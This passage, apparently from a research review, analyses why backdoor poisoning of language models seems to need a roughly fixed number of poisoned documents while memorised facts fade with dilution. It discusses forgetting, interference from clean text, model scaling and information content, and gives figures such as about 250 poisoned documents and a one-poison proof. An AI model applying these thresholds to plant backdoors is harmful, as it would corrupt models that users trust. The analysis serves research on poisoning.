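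Larger models seem to retain training examples for longer. Bordt and colleagues trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four copies of some benchmark questions, then on ordinary data. The copies raised the larger model's accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain had disappeared after another 25,000 steps. The two models' forgetting curves lined up when the larger one had trained on 5.9 times as many tokens, which is the ratio of their sizes. This suggests that the number of tokens over which a model retains an example grows in proportion to the model's size.

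Zuo and colleagues' range comes to 10 to 50 tokens per parameter. As a rough test, suppose every pattern has a lifetime of 30 tokens per parameter in models of any size. The gain-and-decay formula then predicts the ratio of copies needed in the largest corpus to copies needed in the smallest. This calculation does not appear in any of the studies.

| Experiment | Parameters | Growth of corpus | Copies needed, by gain and decay | Copies needed, if only share matters |
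|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million or 2 billion | 4 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Wei and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 5 times | 4.7 times | 5 times |
| Wei and colleagues | 8.3 billion | 5 times | 1.9 times | 5 times |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 7.5 times | 5.5 times | 7.5 times |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Souly and colleagues, compute-optimal | 600 million to 13 billion | 22 times | no change | 22 times |

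One assumption about forgetting therefore produces something close to a count rule in the poisoning experiments and something close to a share rule in the small models of Gu and Bordt. In the compute-optimal series, the lifetime grows with the corpus, so the number of copies needed stays the same. The 1.5 in the first row is also within the limit of 2.5 implied by the failures and successes in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

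Gain and decay also explains why about 3,000 exposures at a constant share weren't enough for Gu and colleagues' model to learn the biographies.

The assumption of one lifetime for every pattern is crude, but it implies that dilution should weaken memorization much less in Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model than in their 1-billion-parameter one. Researchers can test this prediction because the team has released all the models and data.

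Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, better even than when most copies came near the end. Decay alone doesn't explain this. If it were the only factor, late copies should leave the strongest memory, as they did in Wei and colleagues' timing runs.

The shape of the forgetting curve is also uncertain. Backdoors and invented facts both faded roughly with the logarithm of time, which is slower in the long run than the exponential decay assumed above. If a gain instead faded as 1/*t*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1, copies at random positions would leave an average strength of

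*a* × *n* / ((1 − *k*) × *T*ᵏ),

where *T* is the length of the run. This is the intermediate rule *n*/*D*ᵇ with *b* equal to *k*, and it would never turn into a pure count or share rule. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, about 60% of a gain remained after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. A power law through those two points has a *k* of about 0.23, so a tenfold larger corpus would require about 1.7 times as many copies.

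A direct test would keep the larger corpus but group all the copies together at the end, spaced as closely as they were in the smaller corpus. The count and overall share would be the same as in the diluted run, and only the gaps between copies and the text after the last copy would change. If forgetting causes the dilution effect, memorization should return to its level in the smaller corpus. If memorization stayed weak at the same learning rate, the forgetting explanation would be wrong.

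### Interference from other text

How fast a memory fades depends on what the model trains on next. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the model's advantage on the planted questions levelled off above zero, but it disappeared when they trained on a continuous supply of new text. New text keeps changing parameters that the memory depends on, whereas repeated text soon changes them very little.

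Zuo and colleagues' results also suggest that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. They trained a model repeatedly on the same 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems, with web text mixed in. Its accuracy on new problems peaked after about 30 passes when the web text added 0.05 billion tokens to each pass, and after about 125 when it added 0.15 billion. The extra web text lengthened the gap between repeats by only 12%, which is too little to explain the difference alone.

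A backdoor may fade slowly because hardly any other text affects it. Souly and colleagues' trigger was an unusual string, so almost no clean document trained the model to respond to it differently. But an ordinary fact or passage uses common words in common patterns, and much of the web affects how a model continues them.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer evidence that memorized texts differ in this way. They studied Pythia models and separated memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data from those with five or fewer. For each passage, they estimated whether an update on other text would help or hurt the model's prediction of it, using the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the passage's loss. The cosine is 1 if the update helps as much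 as an update of its size can, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it hurts as much as possible.

For passages with many copies, the cosine turned negative after about 256 steps and kept falling, so other text was continually overwriting them. For memorized passages with few copies, the cosine stayed near zero. The researchers conclude that passages with many copies need repetition to undo the overwriting, while memorized passages with few copies can stay memorized without it.

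The researchers took only 32 passages of each kind and reconstructed the updates from saved models because the original updates weren't available. They chose the rare passages from those the final model had memorized, so a rare passage that suffered interference would probably have been forgotten and left out of the sample. The study is about ordinary text, so applying it to backdoors is an inference.

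In the limiting case, the pattern never appears in the clean data, and a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their simplest proof is for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Training minimizes half the squared length of the weight vector plus a constant *C* times the total error.

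Suppose the poisoned example uses a feature that is always zero in clean data, such as a pixel that is black in every picture. The classifier can fit the example by giving that pixel a weight, which doesn't change its answers on any clean picture. If the pixel's brightness in the poisoned example is *r*, training will fit the example whenever

*r* > 1/√*C*.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this condition. It does appear once clean examples overlap with the poison. Let *R* be the length of the longest clean example, and let τ be the largest overlap between the poison and any clean example, from 0 for none to 1 for the same direction. Peinemann and colleagues work out how strong a single poisoned example has to be. Extending the same argument to *n* identical copies among *D* clean examples shows that training is sure to fit the poison if

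*n* ≥ *D*τ*R*/*r* + 1/(*Cr*²).

The first term is a fixed share of the dataset and the second is a fixed count. If *r* and *R* are both 1 and *C* is 0.01, then 100 copies are enough for a dataset of any size when there is no overlap. With an overlap of 0.001, the number needed is 110 among 10,000 clean examples and 1,100 among a million. The same formula can therefore look like a count rule in a small dataset and a share rule in a large one.

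This worst case assumes that every clean example pushes against the poison as hard as it can. If the clean examples push in random directions, they partly cancel out and the first term grows only with the square root of *D*. In Peinemann and colleagues' tests on images, text and tables, attacks worked with much weaker poisoned examples than the proofs require. But their theory lets the attacker make an example as strong as needed, which isn't possible with a document in a training corpus.

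The count rule in this theory also depends on how training penalizes large weights. In the theory, training minimizes the total error plus a fixed penalty, so the penalty matters less as the dataset grows. If training instead minimized the average error plus a fixed penalty, *C* would be proportional to 1/*D*, and the number of copies needed would grow in proportion to the dataset even without overlap.

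Weight decay could have a similar effect in language models, because it shrinks every parameter, including those that no clean text affects. Bordt and colleagues calculated how much of each update's direct contribution remains at the end of training. They estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%. In their experiments, models forgot faster than weight decay alone would imply. So a unique trigger may slow the loss of a backdoor but probably can't prevent it.

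Interference could explain why Souly and colleagues' backdoor resisted dilution while Wei and colleagues' passages did not. It also fits Halder and colleagues' simplified model, in which clean data reduces the damage to ordinary output.

But interference doesn't easily explain why dilution also weakened memorization of Wei and colleagues' biographies, since no web page contradicts the random identification codes in them. Nor can it explain the contrast effect, in which Clarke and colleagues made a backdoor stronger by adding clean examples that resembled the poisoned ones.

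Researchers could test the explanation by planting two backdoors in the same corpus, one triggered by a string that occurs nowhere else and the other by a common phrase. Both would teach the same behaviour, using the same number of documents with the same spacing. If the explanation is right, the backdoor with the common phrase should weaken faster as the corpus grows. If both weakened equally, interference with the trigger couldn't explain the difference between the count results and the share results.

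### When the model grows with the data

A share rule can look like a count rule when larger models train on more data. According to Gu and colleagues' threshold law, the lowest share at which a model learns a fact falls with capacity *M* as 1/*M*ᵅ⁺¹. In compute-optimal training, *D* grows in proportion to *M*. The threshold count is the threshold share multiplied by *D*, so

threshold count ∝ *M* / *M*ᵅ⁺¹ = 1/*M*ᵅ.

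Both parts of this calculation are published, but Gu and colleagues don't combine them in this way. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, model size grows by a factor of about 22. With their estimate of 0.283 for α, the threshold share falls by a factor of 52, but the threshold count falls by a factor of only 2.4. With their measured slope of 1.152, the share falls by a factor of 35 and the count by a factor of 1.6.

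For example, extrapolating from the 410-million-parameter model with the measured slope gives a threshold of about 21 exposures in 12 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model, and about 13 exposures in 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. Each threshold is a share of the training data, but someone who saw only the two counts might conclude that the size of the corpus hardly matters.

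Souly and colleagues' backdoor began to take effect after roughly 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model and 100 to 125 in the two largest. The number needed fell by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5, about what a share threshold predicts.

Bordt and colleagues' compute-optimal runs show directly how growth in model size can offset dilution. The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on questions with a fixed number of copies.

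| Parameters | Training tokens | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

From the first row to the last, each question's share of the training data falls by a factor of 13, yet the gain from 4 or 12 copies more than doubles. The gain from 144 copies shrinks, only because every model already answers about 95% of those questions correctly and larger models do better on new questions. In the same study, adding data to the 124-million-parameter model without enlarging it removed the effect of 12 copies altogether, a dilution effect that would not have been visible in the compute-optimal runs alone.

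Runs at a fixed model size are therefore the better test. A share threshold implies that four times as much data requires four times as many poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues' results for their smallest model are inconsistent with an increase that large. A share threshold also can't explain their fine-tuning results or the similar results in *SilentCall*. The *SilentCall* results come from 161 runs with one 4-billion-parameter model, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Growth in model size can therefore explain the results from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but not these fixed-size results.

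The threshold law can also be tested with the corpus size held constant. If it applied to backdoors, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same 12 billion tokens as the 600-million-parameter one should need only 1/50 to 1/35 as many poisoned documents, or about 5 to 7 instead of 250. If it needed 100, the law couldn't explain the near-constant count.

For memorized text, the advantage of larger models seems to be smaller than that. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a model seven times as large needed about a quarter as many copies, but under the threshold law it would have needed a ninth or less. If the pattern continued, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about a ninth as many copies as a 600-million-parameter model trained on the same corpus. Under a pure share rule, training the larger model on the 22 times larger corpus would then require only about 2.4 times as many copies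 as the smaller model needed.

### How much information a pattern contains

A backdoor may also survive dilution because the model needs to store little information to learn it. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents all teach the same rule, whereas Gu and colleagues' 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits of unrelated facts.

In Gu and colleagues' theory, a pattern is worth storing if each stored bit lowers the loss enough. Storing one bit of a random fact lowers the loss by one bit each time the fact appears, but storing one bit of a rule can lower it by far more.

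Each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens after the trigger. Suppose the backdoor rule takes 100 bits to store and saves 5 bits on each of 600 tokens. Each stored bit then saves 30 bits per document, or 7,500 bits over 250 documents, which makes it as valuable as a bit of a fact that appears 7,500 times. These figures are only an illustration, because Gu and colleagues don't apply their theory to backdoors and nobody has measured how many bits a backdoor takes to store.

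On these figures, the backdoor's share of the training data is far above the threshold at which a model would leave it out to make room for something else. Whether the model learned the backdoor would therefore depend only on the number of exposures, and adding clean data would at first do little to prevent it. In a model with 600 million parameters, the backdoor's share would fall to the extrapolated threshold once the corpus reached about 4 trillion tokens. The count rule would then fail suddenly, even if the model forgot nothing for other reasons.

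The amount of information may also help explain why Hu and colleagues' agents needed far more than 250 documents to learn to run an attacker's command, though that attack also had to survive later training.

Limited capacity is a poor explanation for Wei and colleagues' results. Their inserted texts totaled 79.9 million tokens, counting every copy. Even if no text had been repeated, that would be roughly 400 million bits, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters can store one to two billion bits. Training on only one of the three kinds of text didn't improve memorization either, though it should have if capacity had been the limit.

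To test whether the amount of information matters, researchers could plant two unique triggers in the same corpus, each in 250 documents. One trigger would always introduce a switch to German and the other the same long random string. The two patterns would have equal counts, shares and gaps, but the random string would take many more bits to store. The string may be harder to learn in any corpus, so researchers should compare how much each pattern weakens as the corpus grows. If capacity matters, the random string should disappear first, and a larger model trained on the same corpus should recover it. If dilution weakened both equally, the amount of information wouldn't explain why backdoors and facts behave differently.
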